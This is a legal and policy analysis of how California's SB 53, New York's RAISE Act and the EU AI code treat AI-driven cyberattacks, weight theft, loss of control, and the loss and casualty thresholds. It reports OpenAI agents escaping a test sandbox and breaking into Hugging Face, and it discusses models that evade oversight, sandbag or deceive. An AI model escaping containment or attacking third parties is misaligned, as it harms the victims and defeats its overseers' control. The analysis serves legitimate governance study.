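In the second case, the developer could argue that the injury resulted from the ransomware rather than the theft. SB 53 does not settle how direct the link between theft and injury must be. The EU code avoids this problem by requiring signatories to report a serious theft of weights within five days, whatever the thieves do next.

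### When a model breaks out

When a model escapes a test environment and enters another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the incident is both a security failure by the developer and an attack on the other company.

The EU code covers the threat a model poses to its own developer's security better than SB 53 does. Its definition of insider threats includes AI models, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Signatories must use sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights outside the company's control.

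But a model can leave a sandbox and hack another company without touching its own weights. The security commitment is aimed at unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, so the developer could argue that it had kept it. The developer would still have to deal with the escape as cyber offence or loss of control. The argument would make little difference to reporting, because the code puts serious cyberattacks and weight theft in the same five-day category.

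SB 53's item on weight security refers to "internal or external parties", which probably means people and organisations, not models. A model's break-out fits better under another framework item, on catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, including models that get around oversight. A smaller intrusion may fall outside both. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Wiener considers this omission a mistake.

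Testing for cyber offence can create a security risk, because evaluators need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which is also the most dangerous version to lose control of. The EU code requires signatories to account for this risk and secure the tests accordingly. Outside evaluators must have suitable information security to qualify.

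## Must the model act alone, or is helping a human attacker enough?

In California and New York, a cyberattack can be a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. Helping a human attacker does not count, even if the attack would have failed without the model's help. The EU code covers both kinds of attack.

SB 53's definition is harder to meet for cyberattacks than for weapons. Its weapons clause, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers "expert-level assistance" even when a person does the rest. Suppose a frontier model helps one criminal make a nerve agent and another break into a water plant, and each kills 60 people. The nerve agent attack falls within the definition, but the water plant attack probably does not, because a person directed it.

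Researchers call the extra ability that a model gives a human attacker "uplift". The forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* sums up the law's three kinds of risk as "CBRN uplift, autonomous crime, or loss of control", which separates helping a human attacker from acting alone. The July 2025 version of the bill, which still covered help with a cyberattack, would have made developers describe how they tested for risks from "misuse", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The enacted list of subjects that developers' frameworks must cover does not mention misuse.

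| Instrument | A person attacks with the model's help | The model attacks by itself |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Covered if the model gives precise instructions and the target is critical infrastructure | Covered |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Doubtful | Covered if the conduct would be a qualifying crime |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Not covered | Covered |
| EU code | Covered if the model significantly lowers barriers or increases impact | Covered, at least as loss of control |

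New York's June 2025 text left unclear whether helping a human attacker was enough, because it also covered a model that aided a crime, but only if the model acted with no meaningful human intervention. The Attorney General could have argued that a person who types one request for malware does not intervene while the model writes it. The developer could have replied that the request was the intervention. The amended act has no aiding clause for cyberattacks, so the Attorney General can no longer make this argument.

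### What counts as meaningful oversight?

The cyber clause in SB 53 covers an attack only if there is no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, so an attack with any one of these falls outside the clause. SB 53 does not define "meaningful".

People start most attacks, so if giving the model a goal counted as oversight, the clause would cover little except models that attack unprompted. It makes more sense to judge oversight by what people do during the attack. Someone who tells a model to rob a bank and then goes to sleep is not overseeing the robbery.

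An attacker who picks the targets and approves key steps can stop the model before it breaks in or redirect it to another target. This is probably meaningful oversight even if the model does nearly all the technical work, because the clause concerns human control. The answer might change if the approval is a formality, since someone who clicks "yes" on hundreds of requests without reading them controls very little.

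Some attacks will have both supervised and unsupervised stages. Suppose a gang directs a model as it breaks into a software company, and the model then spreads unsupervised to 300 of the company's customers overnight. Under SB 53, the incident must be one "involving" a model that engages in an unsupervised cyberattack, but not every stage has to be unsupervised. The overnight spread is arguably a cyberattack in its own right, so the whole incident could qualify.

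Proving any of this may be difficult. The developer may have a record of the requests and the model's replies if the attacker used an ordinary account, but if the attacker stole the weights and ran the model elsewhere, perhaps only the attacker knows who approved what.

### Whose oversight counts?

The clause refers to "human" oversight without specifying whose. It could mean oversight by the attacker, the developer or a customer whose AI agent goes wrong.

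Developers commonly monitor how people use their models. If automated logs or occasional checks counted as oversight, a developer could argue that every attack through its service was supervised. But SB 53 refers to "meaningful" oversight, so that argument probably fails when nobody noticed the attack in time to stop it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without proper oversight" and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Similar facts would support a claim that a developer's oversight was not meaningful under SB 53.

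An attacker's oversight arguably should not count, because "oversight" and "supervision" can suggest a responsible person who keeps the model in check, which a criminal does not do. On that reading, an attack would count as unsupervised even if a gang directed every step.

But "intervention" has no such connotation. In the next line of the definition, the legislature specified control by the "frontier developer or user", so its use of "human" alone in the cyber clause looks deliberate. It had also just removed "assist in a cyberattack" from the bill. The better reading is that anyone's oversight counts, including a criminal's. Awkwardly, this means an attack is less likely to fall under the law the more closely a criminal supervises the model.

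### What does "materially contribute" add?

The phrase about material contribution links the developer's activities to the harm, but the incident must also involve one of the three listed kinds of conduct. An attack run by a person therefore stays outside the cyber clause however much the model helped, even if it wrote the malware for a gang.

The phrase "materially contribute" matters more when an unsupervised attack has several causes. A model working alone might enter a hospital supplier's network through a flaw the supplier had ignored for a year, using a password someone else had leaked. The model could still have contributed materially, despite the supplier's carelessness. SB 53 sets no minimum share of the blame, and it does not expressly require proof that the attack would have failed without the model.

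A developer could rely on the law's exclusion for harm involving other software if its model only started an existing hacking tool and the tool did everything else.

### Can the clause on evading control fill the gap?

SB 53 separately covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This clause has no autonomy condition and does not mention cyberattacks, so it could apply if a model attacked a bank while its user watched but could not stop it.

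The clause is much less likely to cover assisted attacks, because a model that follows a criminal's orders is not evading its user. If the criminal used a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, the Attorney General could argue that the model had evaded its developer's control. A court would probably reject that argument, because the clause requires the model to do the evading, and here the criminal did it. The argument would also cover most malicious use that breaks a developer's rules, which would leave the autonomy condition with little effect.

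SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations appears only in the reporting category for deceptive models and applies to tests designed to provoke deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes it too broadly when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation from which OpenAI's models escaped. If a model escaped from a hacking test and caused $2 billion in damage, the exclusion would not remove the incident from the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

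The bigger obstacle is the amount of harm the law requires. The July 2025 version of the bill would have made developers report any loss of control that damaged property, but the enacted loss-of-control category requires a death or an injury.

### Four cases

The examples below assume that a single attack on California's power companies does $2 billion in damage that the laws would count.

| Case | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | SB 1047, final text | EU code |
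|---|---|---|---|
| A person asks for exploit code and carries out the attack with it | Not covered: the model wrote code but did not attack | Probably covered, if the code amounts to precise instructions | Covered if the model makes such attacks significantly easier |
| A gang picks the targets and approves key steps, and the model does the rest | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A person sets a goal and leaves the model to work | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
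| A model attacks unprompted while doing a legitimate task | Covered, unless a "cyberattack" requires hostile intent; the clause on evading control may also apply | Covered | Covered, at least as loss of control |

The second and third cases might differ only in a few approvals from the gang. The model could have the same abilities, exploit the same flaws and do the same damage in both.

That difference matters less when a developer assesses risk in advance. A model that can run most of an attack under light supervision can probably run one without it, and the developer has to consider that possibility. The condition matters more for incident reports, which depend on what people actually did, and for assessing models that write excellent exploits but cannot yet work alone for long.

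### Should help for a human attacker count?

The California Chamber of Commerce argued in 2025 that existing software can already assist in a cyberattack. Security teams use exploit code to test their own networks, and a model that is good at programming will be somewhat useful to a hacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the skills that make OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex good at writing and testing code also raise security concerns. Weapons such as nerve agents are different, because very few people have a legitimate need for expert help with them.

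Human attackers are also responsible for their own crimes. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. He thought it would probably violate federal computer crime law and eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. Chaudhry was not defending the narrow clause, but his answer supports one argument for it, that the authorities can pursue a person who directs an attack but may have no one to pursue when a model acts alone.

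Politics mattered too. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard to write a bill that was "meaningful and impactful" and that the governor would sign, though he was defending the whole law rather than this clause.

The main argument against the narrow rule is that criminals have good reasons to stay involved in an attack. They want to avoid the police, negotiate the ransom and choose victims who can pay. A rule that counts only unsupervised attacks leaves out attacks in which people and models work together.

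SB 53's harm thresholds and its exclusion for public information already rule out most ordinary help, which also weakens the point about ordinary software. If the law covered assistance, a large developer would have to assess the risk and publish a summary, but the assistance would not be banned. The state would not learn from convicting the attacker whether the next model will make the same crime easier.

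Lawmakers could have covered only "expert-level assistance" with a cyberattack, as they did for weapons, or reused SB 1047's phrase "precise instructions". Either would work better for assessing risk in advance, since engineers can test how much a model helps an attacker. The case for requiring incident reports about such help is weaker, because a developer may never learn that its model wrote part of a piece of malware.

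In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. This would cover break-ins far below the $1 billion threshold. But the proposal concerns what models do during development, so it would do little about criminals who use a released model.

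### What OpenAI's framework covers

Developers can choose to cover assisted attacks in their frameworks, and OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. Its definition of cyber offence is almost identical to the EU code's, including the reference to lower barriers for attackers. It sets three tiers of cyber ability:

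| Tier | What the model can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | Run the attack |
| 2 | Gives small organisations substantial uplift, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | May choose the targets and direct the operation |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack | At most, set a high-level goal |

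A model can reach tier 2 by making a small gang much more effective, even if the gang stays in charge, so the framework covers more than the cyber clause in California's SB 53. OpenAI puts autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft, the crimes named in SB 53, under loss of control.

OpenAI's safeguards also deal with human attackers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. Automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to a less capable model.

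SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so California might be able to enforce OpenAI's commitments on assisted attacks. OpenAI could object that the law defines a framework as protocols for "catastrophic risks", and that anything else in the document is voluntary. The Attorney General could reply that OpenAI presents the whole document as its framework under California law. The Attorney General's argument seems stronger, but the statute does not settle the point.

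Even if the commitments are enforceable, OpenAI could remove assisted attacks from its framework, provided it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The current framework already gives OpenAI considerable discretion, since the company uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a threshold.

### The Midas Project's complaints

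The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety commitments. Its first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its older Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

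OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, but it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

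The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

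The ambiguity may help OpenAI less than it seems, because SB 53's good-faith exemption applies to the ban on false statements, not to the duty to comply with a framework. OpenAI would still need to persuade a court that its reading of the framework was correct. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning OpenAI's safeguards against misaligned models, this time for models used on a large scale inside the company.

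In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing the risk tiers described in its new framework, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level.

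This complaint is weaker on cyber risk than on loss of control. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework and their results, but not a tier number. OpenAI had at least published a cyber assessment under another system, whereas the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI could respond that its new framework describes most loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", but that would not excuse omitting the results of an assessment it had carried out.

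California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. Like the Midas Project, he alleges that the company did not follow its own policies, but the complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Neither of the cited laws requires the state to prove that a model acted alone or caused $1 billion in damage. OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

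## How are financial losses from a cyberattack counted?

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count a financial loss only if it is "damage to, or loss of, property", and the losses from a single incident must exceed $1 billion. Neither law gives a method for adding up these losses. An attack that wipes computers is easy to classify, but much of the cost of a large cyberattack often comes from interrupted work, and lost business may not be a loss of property.

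### Why $500 million, and why $1 billion?

California's legislators gave a general reason for setting a high threshold but did not explain the specific figures. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in 2024 that SB 1047, with its $500 million threshold, would prohibit the use of models "only in extreme cases". A year later, it wrote that SB 53's $1 billion threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". The committee did not compare either figure with the cost of past cyberattacks or explain why the second was twice the first.

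SB 1047 was the stricter bill but had the lower threshold. The reason is probably political, since Wiener was trying to pass a narrower bill after a veto.

The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 counts financial losses of any size. As AGORA reproduces the chapter, a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that results in any damage to or loss of property. SB 53 requires developers to report a theft only if someone dies or is injured. The whistleblower chapter uses its wider definition to identify which employees it protects, so it can cover someone whose job is to prevent thefts that would cost money but hurt nobody.

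### Which losses are losses of property?

The wording of SB 1047's cyber clause suggests that it could have covered economic harm beyond property losses. In the version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the clause requires $500 million "of damage" without mentioning property, while the clause on crimes refers to "property damage, or property loss".

The July 2025 version of SB 53 counted damage to "rights in money or property", and the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate and Assembly passed in June 2025 used nearly the same phrase. Both final laws refer to "property" and define it as "tangible or intangible". They also exclude any loss in the value of shares and other ownership stakes.

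It is unclear whether California meant to narrow the definition by dropping "rights in money". In September 2025, after the text had changed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still used the old phrase when it explained the bill. Committee staff may have seen no difference, or they may have reused a passage from July.

The table gives the most likely result for each kind of loss. No court has ruled on any of these wordings.

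| Loss | "Damage" (SB 1047) | "Rights in money or property" (2025 drafts) | "Damage to, or loss of, property" (final laws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom payment | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Repairing computers and restoring data | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Investigators, lawyers and letters to customers | Probably counts | Disputable | Disputable |
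| Lost business | Probably counts | Disputable | Disputable, and weaker |
| Copied trade secrets | Probably counts | Probably counts | Disputable |
| Fall in share price | Disputable | Disputable | Excluded |

A ransom counts because money is property, but ransoms are small compared with the threshold. The chief executive of UnitedHealth, the American health insurer, told the Senate that the company paid $22 million after hackers attacked its subsidiary Change Healthcare in 2024. The security firm Zscaler reported a $75 million payment that year, the largest then known.

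Stolen cryptocurrency is the simplest loss to count. The FBI blamed North Korea for taking about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. If an unsupervised model carried out the same theft, there would be one victim, and the stolen coins would have a market price. But neither law sets a date for valuing the coins, so it could be unclear whether a theft worth $1.05 billion on Monday and $950 million by Friday meets the threshold.

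**Clean-up costs** include repairs, which are a normal measure of damage, so the cost of replacing 10,000 ruined laptops should count. If a company also buys better security software than it had before, the extra cost pays for an improvement. Legal fees and credit monitoring for customers are harder to classify because they result from the attack but repair nothing.

**Lost business** is the category most likely to decide whether a large attack counts. California courts often distinguish it from property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that businesses near a gas leak could not sue in negligence for lost income alone, without injury or property damage. A developer could argue that SB 53 makes the same distinction.

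The Attorney General could reply that SB 53 includes intangible property, and that the Business and Professions Code, which contains the act, elsewhere treats a business's goodwill as property. Courts must also construe the act liberally. And if "property" excluded purely financial losses, legislators would have had less reason to exclude falls in share value. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a share is itself property and its owner loses something when the price falls. A court could decide either way, but a developer would be unwise to leave lost business out of its risk assessment.

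**Stolen data** is difficult to count as a loss because the owner usually still has it. If a model copies a drug company's secret formula, the company keeps the formula, but the secret may be worth much less. The phrase "rights in property" fitted this case better than the final wording does, since the company has lost its exclusive use of the formula. Under the final wording, the Attorney General could still argue that the theft damaged intangible property. If the stolen data were customers' names and addresses, it would be harder to value the loss or to show that the company suffered it.

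The equity exclusion prevents a fall in share price from triggering the law by itself. A 0.5% fall in the share price of a $200 billion company wipes out $1 billion, even if the attack cost the company almost nothing. The exclusion also prevents some double counting, because a share price already reflects the profits that investors expect the company to lose. The committee listed the exclusion among the exemptions that legislators added in response to opposition.

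### Do 4,000 small losses make one large one?

Suppose a model working unsupervised breaks into 4,000 firms, and each suffers $300,000 in property losses. The total is $1.2 billion, but no single firm's loss comes near the threshold.

Under the June 2024 text of SB 1047, the losses could be added together across "multiple related incidents". The same model attacked every firm, so the incidents would probably be related. Losses at 1,667 firms would then be enough to reach $500 million. The cyber clause would apply only if the firms were critical infrastructure, such as small water and power companies.

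The July 2025 version of SB 53 would also have counted the full $1.2 billion, because it covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A plan to rob thousands of firms is a scheme, and a repeated pattern of break-ins is a course of conduct even without a plan.

Under the final laws, the result depends on whether the break-ins form a "single incident". The details of the attack would matter:

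- One poisoned update: the model breaks into a software supplier and sends malicious code to all 4,000 customers at once. This is probably a single incident, because one action caused every loss.
- One flaw, many break-ins: the model finds a flaw in a popular program and uses it against each firm separately over a weekend. This could be one incident or 4,000.
- A long campaign: the model attacks a few dozen firms a day for four months, using different flaws. These are probably separate incidents.

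The drafting history favours a narrow reading. Legislators removed "scheme, or course of conduct", and they could have explicitly covered a "series of cyberattacks", as SB 1047 did. SB 53 also requires the state's reporting form to include "the date of the critical safety incident", which is hard to apply to a long campaign. But the instruction to construe the act liberally supports treating a fast, automated attack as one incident, however many victims it has. Attacking thousands of firms at once is also one of the main things an AI model could do better than a human gang.

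If a court treated 667 of the break-ins in the example as separate incidents, the losses from the other 3,333 would total $999.9 million, and the law would not apply.

### How insurers decide what counts as one event

Insurers have argued for decades about what counts as one event, because their contracts often set a limit or a deductible for each event. English courts distinguish an event from a cause. In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), Lord Mustill described an event as something that happens at a particular time and place, and in a particular way, while a cause can be a continuing state of affairs. Under this distinction, an unpatched flaw is a cause, and each break-in through it might be a separate event. The phrase "single incident" sounds closer to an event than to a cause.

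American courts also look closely at a policy's wording. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that two planes meant two insured occurrences. Juries found one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, depending largely on which policy form applied. Cyber insurers try to avoid such disputes by writing their own rules, which may group losses that share a cause and fall within a set period, but SB 53 has no rule for grouping losses.

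The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of major cyber events, groups losses more broadly. In 2025 it treated the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as one event, because they happened around the same time, the methods were similar and one group claimed both. It put the combined cost at £270 million to £440 million. By that standard, one model's weekend attack on 4,000 firms would almost certainly be a single event. But the centre aims to measure the effect on the British economy, whereas a California court would be interpreting a phrase that legislators deliberately shortened.

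### Real losses against the $1 billion threshold

People, not AI models, carried out the four attacks in this table, so none would meet the autonomy condition. The fifth event, the CrowdStrike outage, was an accident. The last column is based only on the amount, the kind of loss and the number of incidents.

| Event | Estimated cost | Source of the estimate | More than $1 billion in property losses from a single incident? |
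|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion | White House assessment, reported by Wired | Very probably |
| MOVEit thefts, 2023 | More than $15 billion | Illustrative calculation by the security firm Emsisoft | Doubtful: thieves copied data in many separate break-ins |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion | UnitedHealth's results for 2024 | Depends on which response costs and lost business count |
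| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) | Cyber Monitoring Centre | Doubtful unless lost business counts |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Parametrix, an insurance company | Not a cyberattack; most of the cost was also lost business |

NotPetya is the strongest case for counting cyberattack losses as property damage. Russian military hackers hid destructive code in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and the code spread by itself to companies around the world. It ruined computers and data, which is damage to property on almost any reading. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property insurance policies that covered the destruction of data and software. That claim alone was above SB 53's threshold, though it also included lost business.

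The MOVEit thefts had a larger estimated cost but are much less likely to qualify. A criminal group called Clop found one flaw in a file-transfer program and used it to copy data from more than 2,700 organisations. This closely resembles the second version of the 4,000-firm example. A court might not accept that the thefts were a single incident, and the victims also still had their data.

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped car production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack affected more than 5,000 British organisations, including suppliers and dealers. SB 53 does not limit the count to the hacked company's losses, so suppliers' losses could be included, but most of those suppliers lost orders rather than property.

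Whether a financial loss counts can depend on whether a cyberattack caused it. In the CrowdStrike outage, the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. If a model had sent the same update on purpose, the cost could have been the same, but the event would have met at least the first part of the cyber clause.

### How reliable are the estimates?

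Of these figures, UnitedHealth's comes closest to a simple total of receipts because it appears in the company's results. But it leaves out the losses of hospitals and pharmacies that could not process payments, and it includes costs that have little to do with damaged property. Many hospitals eventually received their money, so counting every delayed payment as a loss would exaggerate the harm.

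The Cyber Monitoring Centre modelled the losses from the Jaguar Land Rover shutdown for the company, its suppliers and its dealers, and estimated them at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It warned that the result depended on how quickly production recovered. The loss would be smaller if the company built some of the missed cars later. Parametrix estimated the effect of the CrowdStrike outage on only the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide cost was presumably higher.

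The MOVEit figure is the weakest. Emsisoft multiplied $165, IBM's average cost per record in a data breach, by the number of people whose data the thieves took, roughly 95 million. That average comes from much smaller breaches, and costs do not rise in proportion to the number of records. Emsisoft offered the result as an illustration, but it is easy to mistake for a measurement. The NotPetya total is a rough government assessment, and sources differ even on single victims' losses. Wired listed Merck's loss as $870 million, well below the company's insurance claim.

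Estimates also change over time. After hackers disrupted Change Healthcare in February 2024, its parent company, UnitedHealth, reported costs of $872 million for the first quarter and predicted up to $1.6 billion for the year. The final figure was almost twice that prediction.

If a model had caused that attack alone, its developer would have struggled to know when the loss passed $1 billion. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, but the victims hold the financial records, and SB 53 does not require victims to share them. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained in September 2025 that "all facts may not be known" within 15 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting a developer amend its report, but it does not settle whether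 a credible forecast of $1 billion in losses is enough to start the reporting period.

### Can a developer forecast a $1 billion loss?

A large frontier developer has to consider such losses before any attack happens. The lawyer John Eden doubted that testing could predict them. He was writing about the earlier version of the act in *New York's RAISE Act: A Critical Assessment*, a client alert from the law firm BurgherGray. He argued that adversarial testing can find some failures, but that a controlled environment cannot reproduce what happens when millions of people use a model. He feared "compliance theater", in which companies document tests that predict little.

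Suppose 40,000 firms use a program with a flaw that a model can exploit. If the model breaks into 10% of them before they install a fix, and each loses $300,000, the total is $1.2 billion. If it breaks into only 5%, the total is $600 million. A hacking test can show whether the model exploits the flaw, but not how many firms will be slow to install the fix, how good their backups are, or whether anyone will use the model to attack them.

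Insurers make forecasts of this kind, but their results vary widely. In 2023, Lloyd's of London and Cambridge researchers estimated that a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on severity. Those are losses of economic output, so it isn't clear how much would be damage to property.

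Eden's objection is strongest against a law that requires an accurate forecast. SB 53 requires less: the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer may use thresholds based on a model's abilities. Google already had a similar threshold, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. It covered a model that could help with "high impact cyber attacks" and cut their cost or resource needs by a factor of ten or more. Engineers can at least try to measure that reduction, but it doesn't show how much victims would lose. If attacks cost a tenth as much, a gang might attack ten times as many companies, or it might attack the same number and keep the savings.

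## Could a cyberattack kill or injure enough people to count?

A cyberattack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but investigators have never publicly traced that many casualties to one. The threshold in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act is either that many casualties or $1 billion in property losses, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not meet it.

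### How many casualties each law requires

| Version | Casualties needed | Smallest number that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | "Mass casualties" | Not stated |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | 100 |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured | 101 |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | 51 |

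SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties", and a court could have settled on a number far below 50. Emergency services use the term for an event that overwhelms local ambulances and hospitals, so a bus crash might qualify in a small town but not in Los Angeles. A federal law on assisting local police defines "mass killings" as three or more killings in one incident.

The final laws count deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Summaries often leave out the injuries. For example, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the test as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage".

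SB 53 does not define "serious injury". A stroke patient left paralysed because the hospital's scanner was offline would probably count, if a court accepts that an untreated illness can be an injury. A patient who waits an extra month for a routine operation probably would not count.

### Do ransomware attacks on hospitals kill patients?

Three health economists at the University of Minnesota have produced the most detailed estimates. They did not assume that a cyberattack on a hospital would harm patients. One of them, Hannah Neprash, told Tradeoffs (2023) that much American medical care does not improve patients' health, so a hospital that provided less of it for a week might have harmed nobody.

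*Hacked to Pieces?*, a 2023 working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, identified 74 ransomware attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers linked these attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. At each hospital, they compared patients who were there when the attack began with patients who had left shortly before.

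Patients who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker, so the economists made the same comparison at other hospitals in the same state and subtracted the difference. As a check, they repeated the analysis using hospitals that hackers attacked later. The method depends on hospitals not expecting an attack, and the economists found nothing in the preceding weeks that predicted when it would happen.

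The final version of *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026, *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*) found that an attack made patients who were already in hospital when it began more likely to die there. Their death rate, normally about 3.7%, rose by 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points, or roughly one extra death for every 75 patients.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, reports an estimate of 69 to 76 Medicare patient deaths from hospital cyberattacks over six years. The total is above 50 only because it combines dozens of separate attacks, which average about one death each.

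These estimates have several limits:

- The data leave out most patients under 65, older people with private Medicare plans, and every attack since 2021.
- The size of the effect changed between versions. In the working paper, one of the two comparisons gave a rise of only 0.77 points, which was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.
- McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Some of the patients might have died within weeks anyway, or the data may be too noisy to show a longer effect. In law, bringing a death forward normally still counts as causing it.

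A cyberattack on one hospital can also affect others nearby. During a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). Straw and colleagues cite a small study of cardiac arrests near an attacked hospital, in which the share of patients who survived without serious brain damage fell from 40% to 4.5%. Neprash and colleagues looked at all conditions together and found no clear rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals.

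The evidence is weaker for WannaCry, malware that disrupted more than 80 English hospital organisations in 2017. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* links the attack to a higher hospital mortality index that year. But the disruption lasted only about a week, so other differences between the hospitals may explain much of the gap.

### Düsseldorf, Springhill and Synnovis

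In September 2020, ransomware forced a Düsseldorf hospital to turn away emergency patients. A 78-year-old woman with an aneurysm died after an ambulance took her to another city, and prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation (Hackett, 2020). Two months later, the chief prosecutor on the case told Wired that the delay had made no difference and that her illness was the sole cause of death. Many articles still cite her as the first person killed by ransomware.

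The Alabama case concerns a baby born during a 2019 attack on Springhill Medical Center. Her mother's lawsuit alleged that the attack cut staff off from the screens that showed the baby's heart rate, so they missed signs of distress. The baby was born with severe brain damage and died nine months later. The hospital denied wrongdoing. Straw and colleagues report that the case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the attack contributed to her death.

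The London case has the clearest official finding. In June 2024, the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly and that "a long wait for a blood test result" was one of several contributing factors, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. But the hospital trust says it could not determine whether the attack directly affected the outcome, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack continues to disrupt healthcare in London nearly two years later*.

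The BBC also cites a Health Service Journal count of 170 cases in which patient care suffered. The harm was severe in one case, moderate in 14 and low in the rest. Even if every moderate case were a serious injury, there would be at most 16 deaths and serious injuries, including the death above. Yet the attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025).

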